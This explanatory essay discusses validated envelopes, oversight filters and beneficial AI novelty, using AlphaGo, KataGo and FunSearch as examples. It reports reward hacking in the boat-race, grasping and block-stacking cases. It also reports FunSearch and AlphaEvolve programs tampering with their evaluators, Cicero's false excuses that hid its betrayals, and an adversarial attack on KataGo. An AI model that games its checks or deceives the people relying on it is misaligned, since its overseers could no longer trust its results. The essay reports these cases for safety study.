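# Bounding AI behavior to a validated envelope without forbidding beneficial novelty

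## What a validated envelope is and how it can exclude good ideas

A validated envelope is the range of situations, actions or outputs for which there is evidence that an AI system behaves acceptably. The idea comes from older branches of engineering. Test pilots fly a new aircraft at many combinations of speed, altitude and load, and the combinations that prove safe make up its flight envelope. Makers of automated cars describe an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which they built the driving system. Two papers apply the idea to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's operational envelope as a formally specified space for which the agent holds a certificate. The envelope covers, among other things, the actions the agent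 may take, the subjects it may reason about and the properties that must hold on every run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes requiring testers to specify a bounded mission and behavioral envelope for any agent the military deploys.

The evidence behind an envelope covers only what somebody has already tried, simulated or proved. Anything outside it is untested, but not necessarily dangerous. Some of it would do harm and most of it is probably useless, but a little may be better than anything inside. This last part is *beneficial novelty*, meaning solutions that the designers did not anticipate but would endorse once they understood the effects. A system can easily produce novelty that has no benefit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts how Peter Whidden trained a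 program to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The program left the first room, came to some animated water and flowers, and stayed there because the animation kept producing new screens.

### Where to draw the boundary

Designers can limit a system's actions by listing what it may do, forbidding particular actions, or capping quantities such as speed and voltage. In physical systems, a *runtime monitor* often enforces the caps. It checks the system during operation and, before the system crosses a limit, passes control to a *backup controller* that is simple enough for engineers to have verified. Limits on actions take effect before any damage happens, but they rule out every good solution that needs a forbidden step, and they don't prevent harm that builds up from permitted steps.

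A limit that applies only to finished results lets the AI use any method. A *checker*, usually an automatic procedure, accepts or rejects each result. This arrangement allows more new ideas than any other, but it works only if the check is reliable and nothing bad happens while the result is being produced. An engineer can reject a bridge design before anyone builds it, but rejecting a surgical operation afterwards is no use because any harm to the patient has already happened.

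Designers who trust neither their list nor their check can instead limit how far an AI system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, departs from a *reference policy*, a trusted or familiar way of acting. They then don't have to specify in advance which departures are bad. But because the limit depends only on the size of a departure, it restricts a brilliant one as much as a disastrous one of the same size.

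Designers can instead have an *overseer*, the person or system that judges an AI's actions during training or use, approve or reject plans. An unfamiliar plan can pass if the overseer can follow it. The boundary is therefore the limit of the overseer's understanding, and a bad plan that looks sensible also passes.

### One search, two kinds of surprise

Many of the surprises in this field come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It repeats this, often millions of times, to seek a high total reward over the long run. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, designers teaching a household robot to put away a mug might give positive reward as the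 mug nears the sink and negative reward if it breaks. Nobody has to demonstrate the right movements, so the agent can find better ones than its designers knew. It also has to try actions that nobody has tested. *Safe exploration* means trying untested actions to learn, while keeping the chance of serious harm below a set limit.

The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and the standard example of how the two can differ comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, on the assumption that it would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered its boat in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught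 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a stated goal or rule while defeating its purpose. When the goal is a training reward, it is usually called *reward hacking*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered about 60 cases and pointed out how similar they are to real inventions. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. AlphaGo's Move 37, a Go move that startled experts in 2016, came from a similar kind of search, in which the algorithm kept whatever scored well. The difference was that AlphaGo's specified goal, winning at Go under the rules, was what its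 designers wanted, while a raised underside was not quite what the block-stacking researchers wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues placed such solutions on a spectrum and wrote that they had no objective way to tell them apart. They added that careful specification matters more as search algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that exploits a slight error in the specification, while a weak one may miss it.

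"No objective way" is perhaps too strong. Anyone who watches the boat for ten seconds can see that something has gone wrong, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. People can't tell a loophole from a discovery by the score alone, but they sometimes can with other information, though the amount they need varies. In another experiment, people judged video clips of a robot hand learning to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers had to add visual cues so that the judges could estimate depth.

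### Moves that nobody could have listed

A designer can't avoid these problems by listing the good actions and permitting only those, because the list will fall short when the system is better at the task than the designer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers gave up that ability when they built something stronger than themselves, but they could still expect it to win. In Vingean uncertainty, a person grows less sure of what a system will do and more sure of how things will turn out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write the story of a superhumanly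 intelligent hero.

If Deep Blue's programmers had restricted it to moves they recognized as good, they would have excluded some of its best ones. A shortlist is easier to get right than an exact prediction, and a strong player's five candidate moves will often include the right one. But where the program's advantage lies in ideas its programmers lacked, the list will leave those ideas out. This problem disappears only in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

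Arbital also compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a hypothetical player that draws each move at random from someone's honest probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The two are equally predictable move by move. But an improbable move from Deep Blue is bad news for the opponent, because the program presumably calculated something the opponent had missed, while an improbable move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An overseer can therefore learn very little from surprise alone. It is reassuring only when there are separate grounds for thinking that the system is competent and has the right goal, and the CoastRunners boat met only the first condition. Unpredictability does not prove competence either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system can be hard to predict because it searches a region that people handle badly, even if it is worse than they are overall.

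### The two errors in numbers

Any boundary can block something good (a *false alarm*) or admit something harmful (a *missed harm*). Suppose a system produces 1,000 unfamiliar proposals, ten of which are harmful. Of the 990 harmless ones, 50 are valuable and the rest make little difference. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful proposals and flags 10 percent of the harmless ones.

On average, the filter flags 9.5 harmful proposals (10 × 0.95) and 99 harmless ones (990 × 0.10), about 108 in all. Only about 9 percent of the flagged proposals are harmful, because harmless proposals far outnumber harmful ones. The filter misses an average of half a harmful proposal, or one for every 2,000 proposals screened. If it treats valuable proposals like any other harmless ones, it also blocks five of the 50. If flagged proposals are discarded without review, those five are lost and nobody finds out.

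The filter may well flag valuable ideas more often than other harmless proposals, because valuable ideas are often unusual and the filter is built on familiar cases. If it flagged 40 percent of them, the loss would rise to 20 ideas, but the overall rate of flagging among harmless proposals would rise only from 10 percent to about 11.5 percent, which few people would notice.

If the flagged proposals go to a reviewer instead of being discarded, the reviewer reads about 108 proposals rather than 1,000. A perfect reviewer would stop the 9.5 harmful proposals and release the 99 harmless ones, including the five valuable ones. A more realistic reviewer might release 90 percent of the harmless proposals and, by mistake, 5 percent of the harmful ones. That would recover an average of 4.5 valuable proposals, but it would also release about half a harmful one (9.5 × 0.05), raising the expected number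 of missed harms from 0.5 to just under 1. Whether the recovered proposals justify the added risk depends on how serious a missed harm would be. Discarding every flagged proposal may be right if a missed harm could kill someone, but it is hard to defend if the worst outcome is a lost afternoon of work.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when an event that has never occurred before seems imminent, because it cannot rule out that the event will bring the worst possible reward from then on. According to the paper's proof, these safety handovers take up only a constant number of time steps, however long the agent runs.

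The other obvious remedy is a stricter filter, and that gets expensive fast. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied gates that decide which changes an AI system may make to itself. Suppose that the safe and the unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves on whatever the gate measures. The best possible gate then accepts a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ) of the safe changes. Here δ is the share of unsafe changes that it accepts, Δ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The filter in the example, with δ at 0.05 and 90 percent of harmless proposals accepted, corresponds to a Δ of about 2.9. Tightening it at that same Δ gives these figures per 1,000 proposals:

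| Harmful proposals caught | Proposals flagged | Valuable ones blocked, of 50 | Harmful ones admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 108 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 281 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 569 | 28 | 0.01 |

The strictest filter blocks more than half of the good ideas. Even that result depends on an optimistic distance of 2.9, whereas Scrivens reports measured distances between 0.059 and 0.091 in three systems. At 0.09, a gate that stopped 95 percent of the unsafe changes would let through only about 6 percent of the safe ones, hardly better than the 5 percent that would get through if changes were chosen at random.

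Scrivens's solution is a verifier that accepts a change only when it can prove the change safe. Such a verifier accepts no harmful changes and can still accept some good ones. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35 percent of the safe changes and rejected the rest, though the safety guarantee depended on constants that Scrivens had estimated. The verifier accepts whatever falls inside a ball drawn around a setting already known to be safe, so it cannot accept a good change that lies far from that setting.

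### Control, creativity and a supposed trilemma

A filter of this kind works on a stream of separate proposals. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) considers the harder case of open-ended search, in which a system keeps inventing without a fixed target, much as biological evolution does. The designer sets only the incentives and the environment. The link between incentives and results can be indirect, which makes the search hard to steer. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, for example, and human intelligence emerged. Steering can succeed, as when breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, but the release of cane toads in Australia wrecked ecosystems without solving the original pest problem.

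To illustrate the tension, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies pursuing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, eventually including better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. Ecoffet and colleagues do not choose between the two. They do propose a version of the problem small enough to test, called "selective discovery", which means finding the desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. For example, a researcher could ask an algorithm to find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. They make few confident recommendations and leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension.

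Five years later, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) made the claim more strongly in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They describe an "impossible triangle" of speed (the rate at which a system produces new things), novelty (how original they are) and safety (keeping to constraints and avoiding harm). In an early version they wrote that optimizing two of these "often compromises the third", but in the 2026 version they wrote that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third" and that the trade-off is structural.

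The word "necessarily" calls for a proof, and related work provides an example. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study an agent that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent must never stop exploring. Assuming that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, they prove that every event either happens eventually or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction. They also show that an agent can avoid this result by giving up that performance guarantee and letting a mentor explore for it, less and less often over time. In the long run, it will do at least as well as the mentor, but it is not guaranteed to discover anything beyond the mentor's level.

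A conflict among three requirements can also be proved. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that advises a defender and an attacker with opposed interests. The AI must always tell the defender enough to work out its best strategy, must at least once leave the attacker without enough to work out its own, and must give both the same advice. It cannot meet all three requirements, because an attacker who learns the defender's best strategy can quickly compute the best response to it. The AI can meet any two by advising only the defender, advising both, or advising neither.

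Sheth and colleagues offer no equivalent of either proof. Their evidence is one case, OpenClaw, an AI agent ecosystem that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The case is a good example of growth happening faster than security could keep up, but it includes no slower-growing or less inventive registry for comparison and no measure of novelty. Sheth and colleagues conclude only that capability growth "may outpace" safety mechanisms.

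The paper does define an open-ended system in a way that could support an argument: such a system always goes on to produce something less predictable than what came before. The argument would be that if nobody can foresee the outputs, somebody has to examine each one after it appears, which takes time, so the system must slow down or go unchecked. But the first step confuses predicting an output with predicting whether it is safe. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves but could be quite sure that they would be legal. The last step depends on how long checking takes, which engineers can change. And a badly designed system can improve in novelty, speed and safety at once, so the word "necessarily" could apply only to a system with no such inefficiencies left to fix.

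The trilemma as stated is therefore an assertion, but a weaker claim holds up. If checking capacity is fixed, producing outputs faster means either less scrutiny of each unfamiliar output or a longer queue. In the worked example, doubling the output would leave the reviewer with 217 flagged proposals instead of 108, unless somebody improves the filter or hires a second reviewer.

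## AlphaGo's Move 37 and novelty within fixed rules

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to enclose territory. A computer can instantly check whether a move is legal and, at the end, determine who has won, so a Go program can play moves that nobody has reviewed. The best-known example came in Seoul on March 10, 2016, in the second of five games between AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

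On move 37 AlphaGo, playing black, made a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, because pressing from higher up usually gives the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones on the board had made a mistake. According to the forum post *What was so great about move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, thinking it was a misclick. Redmond, a top-ranked professional, later told the American Go Association that the move "really took me by surprise".

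Lee resigned that game, though it's unclear how much Move 37 contributed. Silver thought it won the game. Another professional, An Younggil, praised Lee's reply and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Later analysis mostly supports the move. When AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the position through KataGo, a later and stronger program, KataGo's top choice was to exchange one pair of moves first and then play on the same point.

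After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It cited "our data" without explaining the calculation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes the figure as AlphaGo's own, and it probably came from the part of the program that predicts human moves. So it is a model's estimate rather than a count of how often people had played such a move. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 open points would have picked Move 37 about 30 times as often as that estimate implies.

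### How the search could prefer an unlikely move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played in Seoul had better networks but the same general design.

DeepMind first trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Given a position, the network estimates the probability that a strong human would play each legal move. In tests, its top choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time.

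A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so moves that led to wins became more likely whether or not they looked human. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. DeepMind then had it play 30 million more games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a *value network* to predict the winner from the position alone.

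During a real game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the human-trained policy network and N is the number of those simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most.

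Suppose a familiar move has a P of 0.3 and a strange one has a P of 0.0001. At first the familiar move's bonus is 3,000 times as large. After 2,999 visits it has shrunk to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as the strange move's bonus before its first visit. The human data no longer favors the familiar move, and the search will try the strange one if the familiar one's results are poor. If simulations through the strange move keep reaching better positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, similarly explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but AlphaGo "can overwhelm that bias".

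AlphaGo's search worked better with the human-trained policy network than with the stronger self-taught one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves, while the self-taught network concentrates on a single best one. Human play was therefore AlphaGo's reference policy, but it only determined where the search looked first. Unlike the quantilizers and KL penalties discussed in a later section, it did not limit how far AlphaGo could depart from human play.

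### Why DeepMind could allow it

DeepMind did not need to judge Move 37 before AlphaGo played it. The rules of Go cover every situation, and the program chose only among legal moves, so even its strangest move could only place a stone on an empty point. The result of a game is unambiguous, and the designers wanted AlphaGo to win, so it could not score well while producing a useless result, as happened in the boat race. If the move had been a blunder, AlphaGo would have lost one game, after playing millions against itself in training.

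Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, wrote that Move 37 signaled that the techniques were ready for real-world scientific problems. That may well have been true, but most such problems lack at least one of these conditions. A chemist can't always tell at once whether a new compound works, and testing a bad one on a patient does more harm than losing a game.

### What an experts-only limit would have cost

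If DeepMind had barred every move that its model of human play gave a probability below 1 in 1,000, AlphaGo would not have played Move 37, but it might still have won the match. Redmond found nothing original in AlphaGo's play in game one, which it also won, and called that play "just plainly strong". The rule would also have barred Lee's best-known move, move 78 in game four, the only game he won. Google gave that move the same 1-in-10,000 figure as Move 37.

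The loss would have been larger over the following years. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play with no human games. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, a few months after Master had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. The margin doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. According to Silver, over 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study. As with Deep Blue, a list of moves that experts already approved would have excluded these new sequences.

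The way a program evaluates positions can also be a hidden limit on its play. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver described a chess game between AlphaZero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, and Stockfish, then the top conventional chess engine. AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row for a better position. Stockfish could consider any legal move, but it evaluated positions by human criteria, under which it was winning easily.

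### What human players learned

Professionals soon began training with programs like AlphaGo. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of moves in human games had been fairly stable until a free program like AlphaGo appeared in 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off about two points higher in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues provides some evidence that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

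In a second study, published in 2023, Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing its estimated chance of winning with that of a superhuman program's choice. Previously unseen moves became more common after superhuman programs arrived, and novelty became associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues also found a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021.

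Some of this novelty was surely copying. *Hybrid social learning* cites research showing that human moves matched a program's choices much more often from 2017 on. A professional who copies a program's move may be the first person to play it, and will also score well when a similar program grades the move. The results show that players absorbed good ideas from outside their tradition, but can't show how many new ideas the players had themselves.

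In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used a different measure. They estimated how strongly the groups of stones and contested areas in a position depend on one another. When this "tension" is high, one move can affect many parts of the board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension began to rise after 2008, well before AlphaGo, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Human error rates also climbed as fights accumulated, while those of the tournament programs seemed to stay low. Professionals apparently learned to enter complicated positions faster than they learned to handle them.

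In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can deliberately learn ideas like the one behind Move 37, their main example of knowledge that a machine has and humans lack. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated them. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, and all four improved. The sample is tiny, but if grandmasters can learn to find such moves, the moves are not permanently beyond human understanding.

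### Where KataGo's strong record ran out

KataGo, the program whose analysis supported Move 37, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 percent of games against it at superhuman settings. It still won 72 percent when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

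The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to recognize the danger in time, and the adversary captures the ring. Human experts learned this strategy without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

An earlier adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. The game ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can cancel a whole territory, even where human players would agree that the stones were dead and remove them. The rules were complete and the result unambiguous, but most human players would have said the wrong side won.

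KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two of their own by training new adversaries against each. One of their defenses was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. In the table, the amount of search is the number of simulations the defender ran per move. KataGo is already superhuman at about 64.

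| Defense | Attack | Defender's search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
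| Vision transformer | Ring, in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did help. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 percent of games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations per move, and defending against any one known attack took few resources. But that attacker needed less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People found the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn to counter them almost one by one.

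KataGo's record was therefore evidence of its strength only in the kinds of positions it had faced, and strong players rarely build rings of this sort. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions outside its own style. If so, self-play led to moves beyond human experience but also left the program unprepared for positions that an amateur can handle.

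### Spending the safety margin

A program can also surprise experts by taking risks that they have learned to avoid. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, made "overbets", bets much larger than the pot. Noam Brown, one of its creators, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot. Libratus sometimes bet everything it had, around $10,000, on a pot of $100 or $200. Good players had avoided such bets, which they associated with bad players, but many later adopted them.

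Diplodocus, a program that Meta built in 2022, played a version of Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players command European powers. In this version, players can't talk to each other. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western border weak. This worked only if France didn't attack, and most French players didn't, because a naval Germany seemed harmless to them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought copying the opening would probably improve his average result. He still refused to play it in full, because he hated the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do very well in.

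Zijlstra also helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, which includes negotiation. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about them. When it was about to betray another player, a filter rejected the honest messages as strategically harmful, and Cicero sent nothing. Afterward it often wrote that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. The requirement that messages match plans did not cover silence or excuses. Zijlstra found that the excuse worked well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

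Dharna and colleagues argue that all three programs exploited the safety margin that human experts keep, because training rewards a high average result while people give extra weight to the worst outcome. The argument fits Diplodocus better than Libratus. A large bet makes a single hand riskier, but the luck largely evens out over thousands of hands. Libratus also mixed strong hands with bluffs so that opponents couldn't easily punish its large bets. Diplodocus's opening relied on a neighbor's restraint, so a French player who has seen it before can attack.

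Whether the margin is worth giving up depends on what happens after a loss. Suppose a cautious plan always scores 40 points, while a bold one has a 70 percent chance of scoring 70 and otherwise scores nothing. The bold plan averages 49 points, so it is better over many rounds. But if a failure ends the series, as it might if it wrecked a machine, the bold plan has only a 3 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. Its expected total over those rounds is about 159 points, compared with 400 for the cautious plan.

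## Program search and AI proofs, where only the result is checked

In program search, an AI system writes a program, a checker runs it and scores the result, and the system builds on the programs that score well. A failed attempt uses only a little computing time, so an approach that fails 99 times in 100 can still be worth trying. Nothing affects the outside world until a person uses the best program, so designers can leave the search method unrestricted and check only the result.

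### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and tried it on the cap set problem. In this problem, a vector is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if their sum in every position is divisible by 3. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find how large a cap set can be.

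With n = 2 there are nine vectors. A cap set that starts with (0,0) and (0,1) can't include (0,2), because the three add up to (0,3), which wraps around to (0,0). Adding (1,0) and (1,1) rules out the remaining four vectors, so this cap set has four vectors, the maximum for n = 2. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and no computer could try every collection of them.

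Checking a proposed cap set is easy by comparison. Any two vectors form a line with exactly one other vector. A set of 512 vectors contains 130,816 pairs, so a checker needs at most that many lookups to confirm that no pair's third vector is in the set. A laptop can do that in well under a second.

FunSearch doesn't ask a language model for a cap set directly. It asks for a short program called a priority function, which gives every vector a number. The researchers wrote the rest of the code themselves. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The search then repeats four steps:

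1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favoring high scores and short programs, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
2. The language model writes a third function to continue the series.
3. The fixed code builds a set with the new function, and the evaluator checks the set and scores it by its size.
4. FunSearch discards any function that crashes, runs too long or produces an invalid set, and stores the others for later prompts.

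The first function in the database gave every vector the same priority. FunSearch divides the database into "islands" that evolve separately, to keep the search from getting stuck on one family of ideas. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a top program on a surviving one.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and a typical experiment used about a million samples from the language model. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and that the creativity came from improving the score in small steps. This suggests that a mediocre source of ideas can lead to a discovery if a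 reliable check rejects the bad ones.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that fixing part of the program may restrict what FunSearch can discover. For cap sets, it excludes nothing in principle, because a priority function that gives the members of any particular cap set the highest numbers will make the fixed code build that set. The restriction only affects which sets have a short description, and it saved the model from rewriting routine code and risking an error each time.

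### How readable code led to a symmetry

The researchers also wanted to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added, which they measured with the capacity C. This is the upper limit of c^(1/n) over all n, where c is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The 512-vector set shows that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. Mathematicians had already raised the lower bound to 2.2180 with "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. The best upper bound was 2.756.

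FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound slightly, to 2.2184. When the researchers read the priority function behind it, they noticed that it used a coordinate's position only through the remainder after division by 4, which grouped coordinates 0, 4 and 8 together and formed three other triples in the same way. So they checked whether rotating the values within a triple left the whole admissible set unchanged, and it did.

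They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so they could work in higher dimensions and raise the lower bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the total gain as the largest in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025), a later program-search system, used the same symmetry in 27 dimensions and reached 2.2203, still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

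In this case a tighter limit on the search produced more novelty, because the researchers took the limit from an earlier result of the search. They could hardly have chosen it in advance. The last FunSearch set contains 237,984 vectors. Someone reading a list of them would have had little chance of seeing the pattern, but the program that generates them is a few lines long. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

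FunSearch also produced a rule for bin packing, the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. In this version, each item had to be placed as it arrived. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does so only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves a larger space that a later item might fill. In simulations with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 percent for the common rule.

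The evidence for the packing rule is weaker. The cap set check covers every pair, so it is conclusive. A test of a packing rule covers only the items generated for it, and the rule might do worse in a warehouse with a different mix of sizes. The rule therefore has a validated envelope, which the cap set doesn't need.

### Programs that fool the checker

FunSearch sometimes raised its score without solving the problem, and Novikov described several examples to Dharna and colleagues. Some programs altered their inputs. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or returned identical vectors that triggered a special case. FunSearch once found where the evaluator stored the correct answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Novikov thought that having a language model write code and then running that code to judge it was particularly prone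 to reward hacking, because the code can interfere with the environment that runs it.

AlphaEvolve, a more recent DeepMind system, evolves whole programs, often thousands of lines long. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave it to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and published several papers on what they found. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function.

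That protection was incomplete. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, the language AlphaEvolve uses, a program can define its own kind of list and set the number returned as its length. An evaluation function that uses this length to count items will accept whatever number the program supplies, even though the function itself is unchanged.

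One defense against this trick is to make the program write its answer as plain numbers and have separate code count them. This works well for cap sets because anyone can take the 512 vectors, write a new checker and confirm the result without running any of FunSearch's code. The tricks Novikov described therefore give no reason to doubt the cap set record.

Other loopholes are harder to foresee. One participant told Bäuerle and colleagues that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and another said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians typically started a short exploratory run, saw what went wrong, changed the setup and tried again before committing to a run of several days. They looked at pictures of the mathematical objects the code produced and at the shape of the score curve, but seldom read the code itself.

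Some of the difficulty came from the need for a gradual score. In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting the cuts gave the search too little guidance, because a near miss scored no better than a hopeless attempt. The DeepMind team suggested letting a program leave some edges uncut, with a heavy penalty. The mathematician worried that slicing 99 percent of the edges was a very different problem from slicing them all. Partial credit guides the search but also rewards results that nobody wants, so it is sensible to allow it during the search and require every edge to be sliced at the end. Another participant asked for something similar, "the best score that has no violations".

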